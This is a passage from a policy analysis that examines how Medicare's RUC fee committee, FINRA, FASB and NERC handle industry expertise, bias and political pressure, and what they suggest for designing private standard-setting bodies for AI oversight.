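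Frankness is much harder to observe. Chan and Dickstein looked for it in the prices paid by private insurers, which often base their fees on Medicare's but don't have to. When Medicare changed a price after a RUC decision, private prices moved by about 0.9% for every 1% change in Medicare's, compared with 0.4% or less for other changes. Insurers also followed high-affiliation decisions slightly more closely than low-affiliation ones but paid somewhat less overall, possibly because they were using the information and discounting the bias.

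This part of the evidence is weaker. Many of the Medicare changes without a RUC decision came from factors like a shift in where doctors performed a service, and insurers had little reason to copy those. The gap between high and low affiliation is a better test, but it was small. According to an article from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, Chan said that better information offsets the committee's lack of impartiality. The results support some benefit from better information, but they don't establish that it is as large as the harm from the committee's bias.

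### Fischer v. Berwick

In 2011 six primary care doctors from Augusta, Georgia, with Paul Fischer as lead plaintiff, sued the government over its reliance on the RUC. They argued that CMS, then headed by Donald Berwick, depended on the RUC so heavily that the RUC was in effect a federal advisory committee and had to meet the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirements for balance and openness.

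A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the case in May 2012 without deciding whether the act applied. Medicare law bars courts from reviewing how the government determines relative values, and the judge held that the doctors were indirectly challenging that process. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2013.

The doctors might well have lost even without the bar on lawsuits, because the act covers a private committee only if the government manages or controls it, and the AMA runs the RUC. But the bar is a warning to anyone drafting a law about advisers. Even if Congress named the RUC in law and required it to have balanced membership, doctors who thought it unbalanced might still be unable to enforce the requirement unless Congress also changed the bar.

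### The 2026 efficiency adjustment

In its proposed fee schedule for 2026, CMS (2025) wrote that Medicare's valuations rested mainly on subjective surveys with low response rates, and that respondents might have "inherent conflicts of interest" because their answers helped to set their own pay. It thought the assumed times for many services were "very likely overinflated". The RUC also reviews only a small portion of services each year, so an estimate can stay in use long after doctors have become faster.

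CMS's remedy was an *efficiency adjustment*, a 2.5% cut to the work values of services that doctors do not bill by time and to the time assumed for the procedure itself. A service worth 10 work units would fall to 9.75, which would lower the payment by about $8. Office visits, behavioural health care and maternity care were among the exceptions. CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of productivity adjustments from the Medicare Economic Index, a measure of the cost of running a practice, rather than by timing procedures. The American College of Cardiology's *Efficiency Adjustment Explainer* (2025) lists the yearly adjustments as 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%.

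CMS adopted the cut with few changes. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), the agency exempted services that were entirely new in 2026 and will recalculate and apply the adjustment every three years.

Doctors' organisations objected strongly. The American Medical Association (2025) calculated that the final rule's combined changes would cut pay for doctors' services in hospitals and similar facilities by 7% overall and raise pay for services elsewhere by 4%. In *What to expect from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*, the association warned that the cuts could lead to worse care and worse health. Its president, Bobby Mukkamala, promised to send CMS "data and details not always easily available to policymakers in Washington".

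Mukkamala's offer restates the usual case for a private adviser. CMS had already proposed not to use the AMA's new 2024 survey of practice costs, citing small samples and low response rates. But CMS had no better survey to replace it, so for the time being the formula still relied on an AMA survey from 2008.

Other objections were about income. In *Stop CMS's Harmful "Efficiency Adjustment"*, the American College of Surgeons pointed out that Medicare's payments to doctors had fallen by 33% since 2001 after inflation. The cardiologists complained that Medicare was cutting doctors' payments for gains in productivity while denying them the yearly inflation increases that hospitals receive. These are reasonable complaints about the overall level of pay, which Congress largely controls, but they do not show that the survey times are right. A 2025 study in the *Journal of the American College of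 Surgeons* gave surgeons more relevant evidence, finding that operations took slightly longer in 2023 than in 2019.

CMS was right to worry about the surveys, but a uniform cut is a poor remedy for the bias that Chan and Dickstein measured, because that bias varied greatly between proposals. Taking 2.5% off two procedures leaves an unjustified gap between them as wide as before. The exceptions to the cut do move some money towards office visits and other services billed by time. Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* quotes CMS as saying that Medicare's advisory commission and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the underpayment of such services.

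A predictable discount could also make the advice worse, because a society that expects CMS to trim its values every three years has a reason to ask for more at the start, as in the Crawford-Sobel model. Checkable evidence is a better answer, and CMS also said it may in future prefer studies that measure time directly over surveys with few responses. Such studies cost money, but they would let officials judge a recommendation without guessing how biased it was.

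In July 2026 CMS proposed several billing codes of its own to replace codes from the AMA's system, and asked whether using the AMA's codes gave doctors contradictory incentives. The American Urological Association read this as a sign that CMS might move away from both the AMA's codes and the RUC. CMS issued the final fee schedule for 2027 on 4 November. CMS could drop the RUC without permission from Congress. It would still have to consult organisations representing physicians, but it could choose different ones.

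## FINRA: brokers who write and enforce their own rules

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulatory organisation, has a firmer place in law than Medicare's fee committee and far more power. It is a private non-profit that writes rules for firms, inspects them and enforces the rules, and it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 of their staff. People who want a private regulator for AI often cite FINRA as a model.

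### The Maloney Act and the duty to join

Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 to regulate the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded shares directly instead of through a stock exchange. The act let dealers form an association and register it with the SEC. They founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of brokers.

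Unlike HIPAA, which names its private advisers, the Maloney Act sets conditions that any registered association must meet. The SEC summarised them in a 1996 report on NASD. The association must have rules designed to prevent fraud and protect investors, and must discipline its members fairly. It may not fix minimum profits or discriminate unfairly among customers or dealers. In principle the SEC could register a second association on the same terms, although FINRA has no real competitor.

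William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulation while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him in an account of how that restraint weakened over time. In 1975, after gaps in self-regulation had become clear, Congress gave the SEC authority over more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions.

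Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* (2026). A firm that FINRA expels now usually has to leave the business, which is why a federal appeals court objected in 2024 to expulsions that take effect before the SEC has reviewed them.

### How the day-trading rule changed

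FINRA changes its rules under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, and a recent change to its day-trading rules went through all the usual steps. Day traders buy and sell the same security within a day, often using some money borrowed from their broker. From 2001, a customer who made four or more such trades in five business days generally had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. Regulators had worried that commissions would add to traders' losses, but many brokers have since stopped charging them.

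In October 2024 FINRA asked the public whether the rule still made sense. It received about 65 comments, according to its filing in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2026), and most called for major changes or abolition. FINRA then consulted a cross-section of firms, which asked for a rule that would let them block any trade a customer's account could not support. Industry groups had pointed out that many firms could already calculate each customer's risk in real time. This was useful technical knowledge, because counting trades is a crude way to control risk if the broker can measure it directly.

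FINRA normally shows a draft to its advisory committees, including one for small firms and one for large firms, before its board votes. The board approved this proposal, and FINRA filed it with the SEC on 29 December 2025. The SEC published it on 14 January 2026 and took comments until 4 February. A week before comments closed, the SEC extended its deadline for a decision. FINRA answered the comments in March and amended the timetable in April. The SEC approved the rule on 14 April in an order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026). The rule took effect on 4 June, and FINRA gave firms that need longer until 20 October 2027.

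The new rule also suits the industry. FINRA expects it to lower firms' costs, and it may bring in more small investors. Robinhood, a brokerage popular with such investors, welcomed the change, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Plan Removing Day Trading Limit for Small Investors* (2026). Robinhood's chief legal officer joined FINRA's board in 2026, after the board voted on the proposal. The SEC noted that public comments "overwhelmingly supported" the plan, but people who want to trade more are probably more likely to write to a regulator than people who will lose money by trading more.

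The SEC decides whether a FINRA proposal is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. It has up to 240 days from publication, and if it misses the final deadline, the law treats the proposal as approved. The SEC cannot rewrite a pending proposal, although its staff can ask FINRA for changes. Under section 19(c), it can also add to or delete from FINRA's existing rules through its own rulemaking. An agency that can only approve or remand a private body's proposals has no such option if that body refuses to act.

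Some rules, mostly those covering fees, administrative matters and changes that the law treats as uncontroversial, take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the rule, and the public comments on it while it already binds firms. In April 2026, for example, FINRA (2026) filed two new fees to pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a national record of orders and trades, and both took effect the same day.

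FINRA makes few filings for a body of its size. It numbers them in order each year, and the day-trading proposal, filed two days before the end of 2025, was number 17. In 2024 it had reached number 10 by early July, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*. SEC approval is not automatic. In spring 2026 the SEC opened formal proceedings on two proposals, one about brokers' outside activities and one about helping companies raise capital.

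### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s NASD regulated dealers and also owned Nasdaq, the country's second-largest stock market. Nasdaq dealers, known as market makers, quoted a *bid* price at which they would buy a share and a higher *ask* price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the *spread*, was a cost to investors. Most shares above $10 traded in eighths of a dollar, so the spread could be as narrow as 12.5 cents.

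In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, the finance academics Christie and Schultz (1994) studied the quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If the bid and the ask are both even eighths, the spread is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose at least $250, instead of $125 at the narrowest possible spread. Trading activity and other factors that usually affect spreads did not explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were implicitly colluding.

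Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) showed that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half. The press coverage may not have been the only cause, because a senior NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting on 24 May to narrow their spreads. But if the wide spreads had reflected the real cost of dealing, they would hardly have shrunk so fast.

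Godek (1996) rejected the collusion theory in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* and blamed *preference trading*, in which brokers often sent customers' orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price in the market. A dealer who quoted a better price therefore won little extra business. Preference trading probably weakened competition, but it cannot explain what traders told the SEC's investigators.

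The SEC opened its inquiry in autumn 1994, took testimony from traders and reviewed thousands of hours of telephone recordings. Traders described an unwritten rule that dealers whose spread in a share was 75 cents or more should quote it only in even eighths. Those who broke the rule received harassing calls, and some dealers refused to trade with them. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, so habit and peer pressure may have been enough to sustain the rule.

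The most persuasive evidence came from Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. The same dealers, trading the same shares, used odd and even eighths almost equally there. A better price on Instinet did not change the price that dealers had to give ordinary customers, so they could compete with one another without reducing their profits from the public.

### What NASD knew and what changed

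NASD had known about the practice for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, discussed the unwritten rule and the telephone calls with NASD staff present, and decided that the matter was one for a trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive told NASD's management about the missing odd eighths and recommended protecting dealers who narrowed their spreads, but NASD did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit the finding.

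The people who knew the market best were also profiting from the practice. Two outsiders were able to force action because price data were public. Without the data they would have had only rumours, which NASD had already shown it could ignore. *Forbes* had reported the harassing calls in August 1993 without prompting an investigation.

Market makers also influenced enforcement. NASD's staff needed permission from committees of members to bring disciplinary cases. NASD vigorously pursued firms that made heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, which market makers disliked, but rarely punished dealers who refused to honour their own quotes. From 1991 to 1994, it brought at most two such cases a year against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

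The SEC censured NASD in August 1996 and acknowledged that it had a responsibility of its own to prevent such conduct. By then NASD had begun to follow the advice of a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, which it had appointed in 1994. It put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. In its settlement with the SEC, NASD also agreed to:

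- protect its staff's independence in disciplinary and regulatory matters;
- remove the committees' power to block cases;
- have professional hearing officers preside over disciplinary hearings;
- build a fuller record of orders and trades.

It committed $100 million to better surveillance and more staff. In 1998, 37 brokerages settled a lawsuit by investors for $1.03 billion.

The SEC also changed the market's rules. From January 1997, Nasdaq's public quotes began to include dealers' prices on systems such as Instinet (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). This may have helped investors as much as the new board did, because dealers could no longer keep their best prices out of the public quotes.

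### The board, the money and the staff

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, sold its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. The proceeds created most of FINRA's reserve, which was worth $2.3 billion at the end of 2025.

According to FINRA, 11 of the board's 22 seats are for public members, ten are for the industry and one is for the chief executive. FINRA described the public seats as a majority in an announcement of election results, but they are exactly half. Public members may not have a material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation, but people who have retired from the industry can qualify. In August 2026 the public members included former executives of Morgan Stanley and the investment bank Piper Sandler, several former regulators and one person who worked for the Texas teachers' pension fund. None was listed as working for a consumer group. Scott Curtis, the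 chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, chairs the board.

Firms elect seven of the industry members. Large firms elect three and small firms elect three, and FINRA (2026) counted 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones in April 2026. Apart from the chief executive, the board appoints all the other members, including every public member, from candidates chosen by its own nominating committee. The SEC does not choose the public members, so their independence depends partly on the industry members they are supposed to balance.

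FINRA also limits market makers' influence on committees below the board. FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026) restricts them to half the seats on a committee that advises on over-the-counter trading, whereas they held more than half the seats on NASD's old Trading Committee.

FINRA's fees are mandatory, so brokerage firms cannot withhold funding as a donor might. Its operating revenue was $1.66 billion in 2025, after it set aside $150 million for rebates to its members. Of that revenue, 60% came from fees based mainly on firms' revenue, trading and number of brokers, 23% from charges for particular services, and 17% from contract work, such as surveillance for exchanges.

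FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.22 billion, about 10% below the 2025 budget. FINRA keeps fines out of the budget and doesn't consider them when it sets pay, which removes an obvious financial motive for punishing firms. Its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, largely through voluntary buyouts.

### The case for FINRA and its critics

Supporters argue that a private body can move faster than a government agency. The day-trading change took about a year and a half from the first request for comments to approval, while HHS spent decades on claims attachments. But the old day-trading rule had lasted 25 years, and FINRA admitted that parts of it were outdated. Cato also points out that the more closely a government supervises such a body, the more it brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

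The argument about pay is stronger. FINRA's policy is to pay market rates, and it can do so without asking Congress for money. In 2024 it spent about $1.1 billion on pay and benefits, or roughly $260,000 per employee. Taxpayers do not fund FINRA, although firms can pass its fees on to customers.

The industry's money also pays for expertise that no committee of volunteers could offer. In 2025, FINRA processed an average of 885 billion market events a day to look for manipulation across exchanges, which no single firm can see as a whole. Brokers still help by sitting on its committees and some disciplinary panels, but FINRA has a large permanent staff that can check much of what they say.

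Critics call FINRA opaque. The *Washington Examiner* has described such bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". FINRA replies that it answers to Congress and the SEC, and that federal auditors review the SEC's oversight of it. It publishes its accounts, budget, rule filings and the comments it receives on draft rules. In an earlier round of changes, it extended its usual comment period from 45 to 60 days. This record is respectable on rules and money but less reassuring on committee discussions, where NASD buried the odd-eighths problem, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require committees run by private organisations to open their meetings.

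Small firms have a reasonable complaint about costs, because the annual fee per broker falls as a firm grows. FINRA says its total fees were the smallest share of members' revenue in 15 years. Barnes (2026) reports in *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* that FINRA has also given money back, including the full $1,200 minimum annual fee for 2025. Small firms have their own advisory committee and the same number of elected seats as large firms, which gives them more say than they would have if votes were allocated by revenue.

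The evidence on whether FINRA punishes its members too lightly is harder to interpret. FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, according to a law firm's count in ThinkAdvisor (2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports a steady fall over the past decade. Yet fines, restitution and repaid profits rose by 77% in 2025, to $154 million, and FINRA barred 187 people from the industry. The totals alone don't show whether cases fell because brokers behaved better, because FINRA concentrated on serious offences, or because it went easy on its members.

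FINRA responds that it now corrects more problems before they become cases. Under *FINRA Forward*, a reform programme that began in spring 2025, it expanded a scheme that sends firms alerts about possible breaches and lets them fix them informally. Firms resolved 602 of these alerts in 2025. FINRA also completed more than 30 updates to its rules and guidance that year, merged its enforcement and supervision departments, and later simplified first inspections for lower-risk firms.

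An early warning can protect investors sooner than a disciplinary case that takes years. But most of these reforms ease demands on the firms that fund FINRA. NASD made a similar mistake when it treated its members as customers and asked them to rate its examiners. The SEC warned in 1996 that too much concern about members' dissatisfaction could undermine investor protection. To judge whether FINRA is repeating that mistake, outsiders would need to know which faults firms are fixing informally and how many recur.

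## The accounting standards board: independent money and political pressure

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. Like FINRA, it depends on compulsory fees, but the companies that pay them have no vote, whereas brokerage firms elect part of FINRA's board. FASB's rules determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue and how large a loss a bank must report on a bad loan. Investors judge companies by these figures and many executives' bonuses depend on them, so companies care a great deal about the rules, even though they only change how companies report.

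The SEC has had the power to write accounting rules since the 1930s but has mostly left the work to private bodies. FASB began in 1973, and the SEC recognised its standards as authoritative that year. Congress gave this arrangement a firmer legal basis in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

### Sections 108 and 109

The act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), does not name FASB. Section 108 lets the SEC recognise accounting principles as "generally accepted" if they come from a body that meets certain conditions. The body must:

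- be private;
- have trustees who serve in the public interest, most of whom have not worked for an accounting firm in the past two years;
- receive its funding as section 109 provides;
- have procedures for considering changes promptly and deciding them by majority vote;
- consider how to keep its standards current and how far to align them with international ones.

The SEC must also find that the body can improve financial reporting and investor protection. The SEC (2003) decided in a policy statement that FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, met the conditions. Listed companies must therefore follow FASB's standards unless the SEC directs otherwise. The SEC could also recognise a second body, since the act does not limit the number.

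The condition on trustees limits the influence of auditors, whom the scandals had discredited, but fails to limit the influence of executives at the companies that must follow the standards.

Section 109 replaced voluntary contributions with a levy on listed companies, which each pay in proportion to their stock market value:

company's fee = total levy × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all paying companies)

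The averages cover the 12 months before the budget year. A company that makes up 1% of the total value pays 1% of the levy. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, reports that 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million in 2024, an average of about $4,900 each. The 2026 levy is about $29 million, and FASB's budget is $55.3 million. FASB also has income from publications and investments.

A company that dislikes a standard cannot withhold its share of FASB's levy, and Congress does not have to vote on the money each year. The SEC reviews the levy annually but has no formal power to approve FASB's budget. The SEC does have to approve the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect auditors. For 2026 the SEC cut the audit board's budget by 9.4%, while FASB's fell by about 1%.

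FASB is also freer than FINRA to make rules because its standards don't need the SEC's approval. The SEC can still reject a standard or write its own, and section 108 expressly preserves that authority. In 2003 the SEC said that if FASB could not settle an urgent question in time, FASB should say so promptly and suggest a solution. FASB therefore can't block an urgent rule by failing to act. The SEC has rarely rejected a standard, though in 1978 it declined to impose FASB's method of accounting for oil and gas exploration, which many smaller producers opposed.

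### Why members give up their jobs

The foundation's trustees appoint FASB's seven members for five-year terms, renewable once. The SEC expects to hear about an appointment in advance and to give its views, but the trustees make the final choice. In 1996 the foundation, in consultation with the SEC, changed its own board to include more trustees with no special interest in the outcome of accounting rules.

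FASB's members work full time and must cut their ties with former employers. Its predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board, consisted of part-time volunteers who kept their jobs, many of them at accounting firms. A partner in such a firm had a reason not to vote for a rule that the firm's largest clients opposed. In 1972 a committee under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended replacing the volunteers with a full-time, paid board. The act does not contain the stricter rule for FASB's members, since Section 108 restricts only the trustees' ties.

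People who leave their firms gradually lose touch with current practice. FASB partly makes up for this with its Emerging Issues Task Force, a part-time and mostly unpaid panel of auditors, executives, investors and academics. The panel's conclusions take effect only if FASB ratifies them, so its members can keep their jobs and contribute what they know without having the final vote.

### Stock options, 1993 to 2004

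A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company grants a manager options on 10,000 shares at $50, the current market price. Under a 1972 rule, companies generally recorded as an expense only the difference between the market price and the option price on the day of the grant, which here is zero. But the options have value, because the manager gains if the shares rise and loses nothing if they fall. If a pricing model values each option at $20, the company has given the manager $200,000 in pay without reporting an expense.

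FASB took up the problem in 1984. In June 1993 it proposed that companies estimate the value of options when granting them and deduct it from profits over the period in which employees earned them. Technology companies, which relied heavily on options to pay staff, led the opposition, and the largest accounting firms joined them. The critics made the fair technical objection that pricing models designed for tradable options were unreliable for options that employees could not sell. They also warned that lower reported profits would make it harder for young companies to raise money, which is a poor reason to leave a real cost out of the accounts.

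In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for Senator Joseph Lieberman's resolution urging FASB to drop the proposal. The resolution had no legal force, but later that year Lieberman introduced a bill to require SEC approval for new FASB standards. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, advised FASB to retreat, and later called that advice his biggest mistake as chairman. FASB gave way in December 1994. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to deduct the cost but allowed them to disclose it in a footnote instead.

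FASB had not changed its technical opinion. Its 1995 standard says that the board chose disclosure "to bring closure to the divisive debate on this issue", and that it did not consider disclosure the best accounting.

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, hundreds of companies voluntarily began to deduct the cost of employee stock options from their earnings. The international accounting board required the deduction in February 2004, and FASB proposed it again in March. Technology companies lobbied Congress again. In July the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five top executives. It would also have had companies value those options as if share prices never fluctuate, which removes much of an option's estimated value. The Senate did not pass the bill, and FASB issued its standard in December, 20 years after it took up the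 problem.

FASB relied partly on donations when it lost in 1994 and had the levy when it won in 2004. But by 2004 the scandals and the international standard had also strengthened its position, and the Senate did not side with the companies as it had in 1994. The levy may have helped, but this comparison can't show how much.

### Fair value in 2009

During the financial crisis, banks held large amounts of mortgage securities that few people wanted to buy. FASB's standards required banks to report many of these at *fair value*, the price they would receive in an orderly sale. If a fall in value was more than temporary, the bank had to deduct all of it from earnings. Banks complained that the few recent sellers were desperate, and that using their prices exaggerated losses and made sound banks look short of capital.

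Congress had ordered the SEC to study fair-value accounting. In December 2008 the SEC's staff advised against suspending it, after finding that it did not appear to have played a meaningful role in that year's bank failures. They also recommended more guidance on valuing assets in inactive markets and a review of how banks reported lasting losses.

On 12 March 2009, FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Paul Kanjorski. Members of both parties told Herz to change the rules quickly, and Kanjorski warned that Congress would act if FASB did not. FASB published proposals within days, allowed about two weeks for comment and voted on 2 April. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that 31 financial firms and trade groups had formed a coalition on the issue and spent $27.6 million in the first quarter lobbying on this and other matters.

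FASB gave banks more freedom to use their own estimates when there was little trading. It also changed how banks reported losses. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that would now sell for $60, and expects borrowers' defaults to cost it $10. If the loss was more than temporary, the bank previously had to deduct $40 from earnings. Under the new rule, a bank that did not intend to sell the bond, and probably would not have to, deducted only $10. It reported the other $30 separately, and that part generally did not reduce the capital that bank regulators counted. FASB adopted the change to loss reporting by three votes to two.

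The change had some technical support. The SEC's staff had asked FASB to reconsider these losses, and $10 may be a better estimate of what a patient owner will lose. But the staff had not recommended rewriting the rules in three weeks. Pressure from Congress set the timetable, and the close vote suggests it may have affected the result.

By 2009 the levy was well established, and no bank could cut off FASB's money. The banks instead went to Congress, which could take away FASB's authority. A compulsory levy keeps companies from using funding to pressure a standards body, but it doesn't protect the body from pressure they apply through legislators.

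### The 2025 threat to the budget

Legislators later threatened the levy itself. In December 2023 FASB required companies to list the countries and states that receive at least 5% of their income tax payments. Investors supported the standard, but business lobbies disliked it, according to *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* (Flook and Leddy, 2026). Republican members of the House had already urged FASB to withdraw the plan, arguing that it would expose American multinationals to foreign tax audits and reveal their tax strategies to competitors.

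Congress does not vote on FASB's levy, but it controls the spending of the SEC, which must review the levy. In July 2025 House Republicans proposed to bar the SEC from spending money to "review or approve" FASB's budget until FASB withdrew the standard, as Accounting Today's *House Republicans propose to withhold funds from FASB* reported. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, called the proposal "Congress meddling where it has zero expertise".

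The final spending law left the threat out, and FASB kept the standard. A House spending bill in April 2026 did not include the threat either. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that the threat was "unprecedented". Congress could remove this weakness by letting the levy continue at the previous year's level whenever the SEC's review is late.

### Gadinis's proposal for an AI standards board

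In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (September 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes accounting as a model for AI oversight. He argues that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the President's control, so a new AI regulator would be too. He wants an independent board to write requirements for frontier AI developers, and auditors to check whether each developer has met them.

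He points out that developers already publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and that some let outsiders test models before release. But he thinks companies cannot make these efforts credible by themselves, because nobody independent verifies that they followed their own procedures.

Gadinis's main example is the international accounting board. Professional bodies set up its predecessor in 1973, and Gadinis describes it as a club for its first 25 years. After the SEC refused to recognise its rules, a reform in 2001 created a full-time board whose members left their firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis says FASB, the American board, has the same design.

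The comparison is sound on membership. Full-time members without an employer to please are a clear improvement on volunteers from the regulated companies. FASB stood by its technical opinion on stock options even when it gave way on the rule.

This model is much weaker on independence from government. American companies follow FASB's standards because the SEC requires them to, and Gadinis himself says the SEC now answers to the President. An AI board on this model would also need an agency to recognise its standards, and a president who controlled that agency could threaten to withdraw recognition. But a government agency can also be useful, as when the SEC's refusal to recognise the international board's old rules helped bring about the reform that Gadinis admires.

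That board has given way to political pressure too. In October 2008, after European leaders demanded relief for banks, it skipped its usual consultation and let companies move some assets out of fair-value categories.

The auditors in the proposal would carry out inspections, whereas FASB only writes standards. The nearest precedent for these auditors is the audit board, whose budget the SEC cut in 2026. Congress gave the SEC more control over the people who inspect auditors than over those who write accounting standards, and it might well make the same distinction for AI.

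A board that sets AI standards should also expect at least as much political pressure as FASB faced, and possibly more, because its requirements could delay the release of a valuable model. FASB proposed only that companies report the cost of paying staff in stock options, and 88 senators still voted against the plan.

In another response to the *Slaughter* decision, Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* proposes insulating the technical work of measuring what AI systems can do, while leaving elected officials to decide how to respond. The proposal would build on CAISI, the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. This division of labour is useful, but FASB's experience suggests that measurement would soon be drawn into politics. The value of an option and the size of a bank's loss are both questions of measurement, and companies appealed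 to Congress over both because the answers affected their reported profits.

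## Electric grid reliability: a law that tells the regulator to respect expertise

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American electricity regulator, can approve a reliability standard for the power grid or send it back, but only a private organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), can write one. By contrast, the SEC can write its own accounting standard if one from FASB is late or wrong. The law also requires FERC to respect NERC's technical knowledge.

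Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the Northeast, and for decades its rules were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken NERC's rules, and Congress made such rules compulsory in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC the next year, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007.

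### What section 215 requires

Section 215 lets FERC certify one "Electric Reliability Organization", but doesn't name NERC as that body. The organisation must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, while giving them fair representation. It must develop its standards openly, with public comment and a balance of interests. Electricity users pay for it through compulsory charges, and FERC approves its budget each year. NERC can fine companies that break a standard, subject to FERC's review.

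The U.S. Code (2014) allows FERC to approve a standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when judging the standard's content, but it may not defer to NERC on how the standard affects competition. This exception is sensible because a utility gains from a technical rule that keeps a rival's generator off the grid.

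"Due weight" leaves the judgement with FERC. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress told NERC to presume that certain regional proposals are sound unless someone shows otherwise. It could have told FERC to presume the same of NERC's proposals, but chose a looser phrase.

Unlike the SEC, which can amend FINRA's rules, FERC cannot amend a standard itself, but it can order NERC to propose one on "a specific matter". *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a law article, discusses how far such an order may prescribe the standard's content as well as its topic. An order that dictated every word would amount to rewriting the standard. In practice, FERC describes the problem, often suggests a solution, and lets NERC offer an alternative that works equally well.

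### From request to binding standard

NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) sets out the route that a standard takes:

1. Anyone may submit a request. A Standards Committee, which the industry elects, accepts it, returns it for more work or rejects it with written reasons.
2. The committee appoints a drafting team of industry experts. NERC's staff advise the team but have no vote. The committee can reject a draft, but it can't order the team to change the technical content.
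3. NERC publishes the draft for at least 45 days of comment, and companies and other registered voters vote during the last ten.
4. If the draft fails, the team can revise it and hold another ballot. There is no limit on the number of ballots.
5. Once the draft has enough support, a final ballot confirms the result. The team can skip this step if support has reached 85% and it has dealt with the objections.
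6. NERC's trustees decide whether to adopt the standard. Apart from the chief executive, they must be independent of the industry, although industry representatives elect them.
7. FERC approves the standard or sends it back.

A ballot needs replies from at least 75% of the voters who signed up for it, and two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour. Abstentions count towards the 75% but not towards the result. In ballots before the final one, NERC ignores any "no" vote without a comment, so opponents have to tell the drafting team what is wrong.

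### How the votes add up

Voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small customers, and government bodies. Each segment has a weight of 0.1 per vote for or against, up to a maximum of 1. NERC multiplies each segment's weight by the share of its votes that are "yes", adds up the results and divides by the total weight.

Suppose that only three segments vote:

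| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Share in favour | Weighted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Generators | 18 | 2 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Small customers | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Total | 82 | 42 | 2.4 | | 1.90 |

Weighted support is 1.90 ÷ 2.4, or 79%, so the standard passes. In a simple count it would have had 66% and narrowly failed. The weighting gives each small customer ten times the influence of a transmission owner, which keeps the most numerous group from winning by numbers alone.

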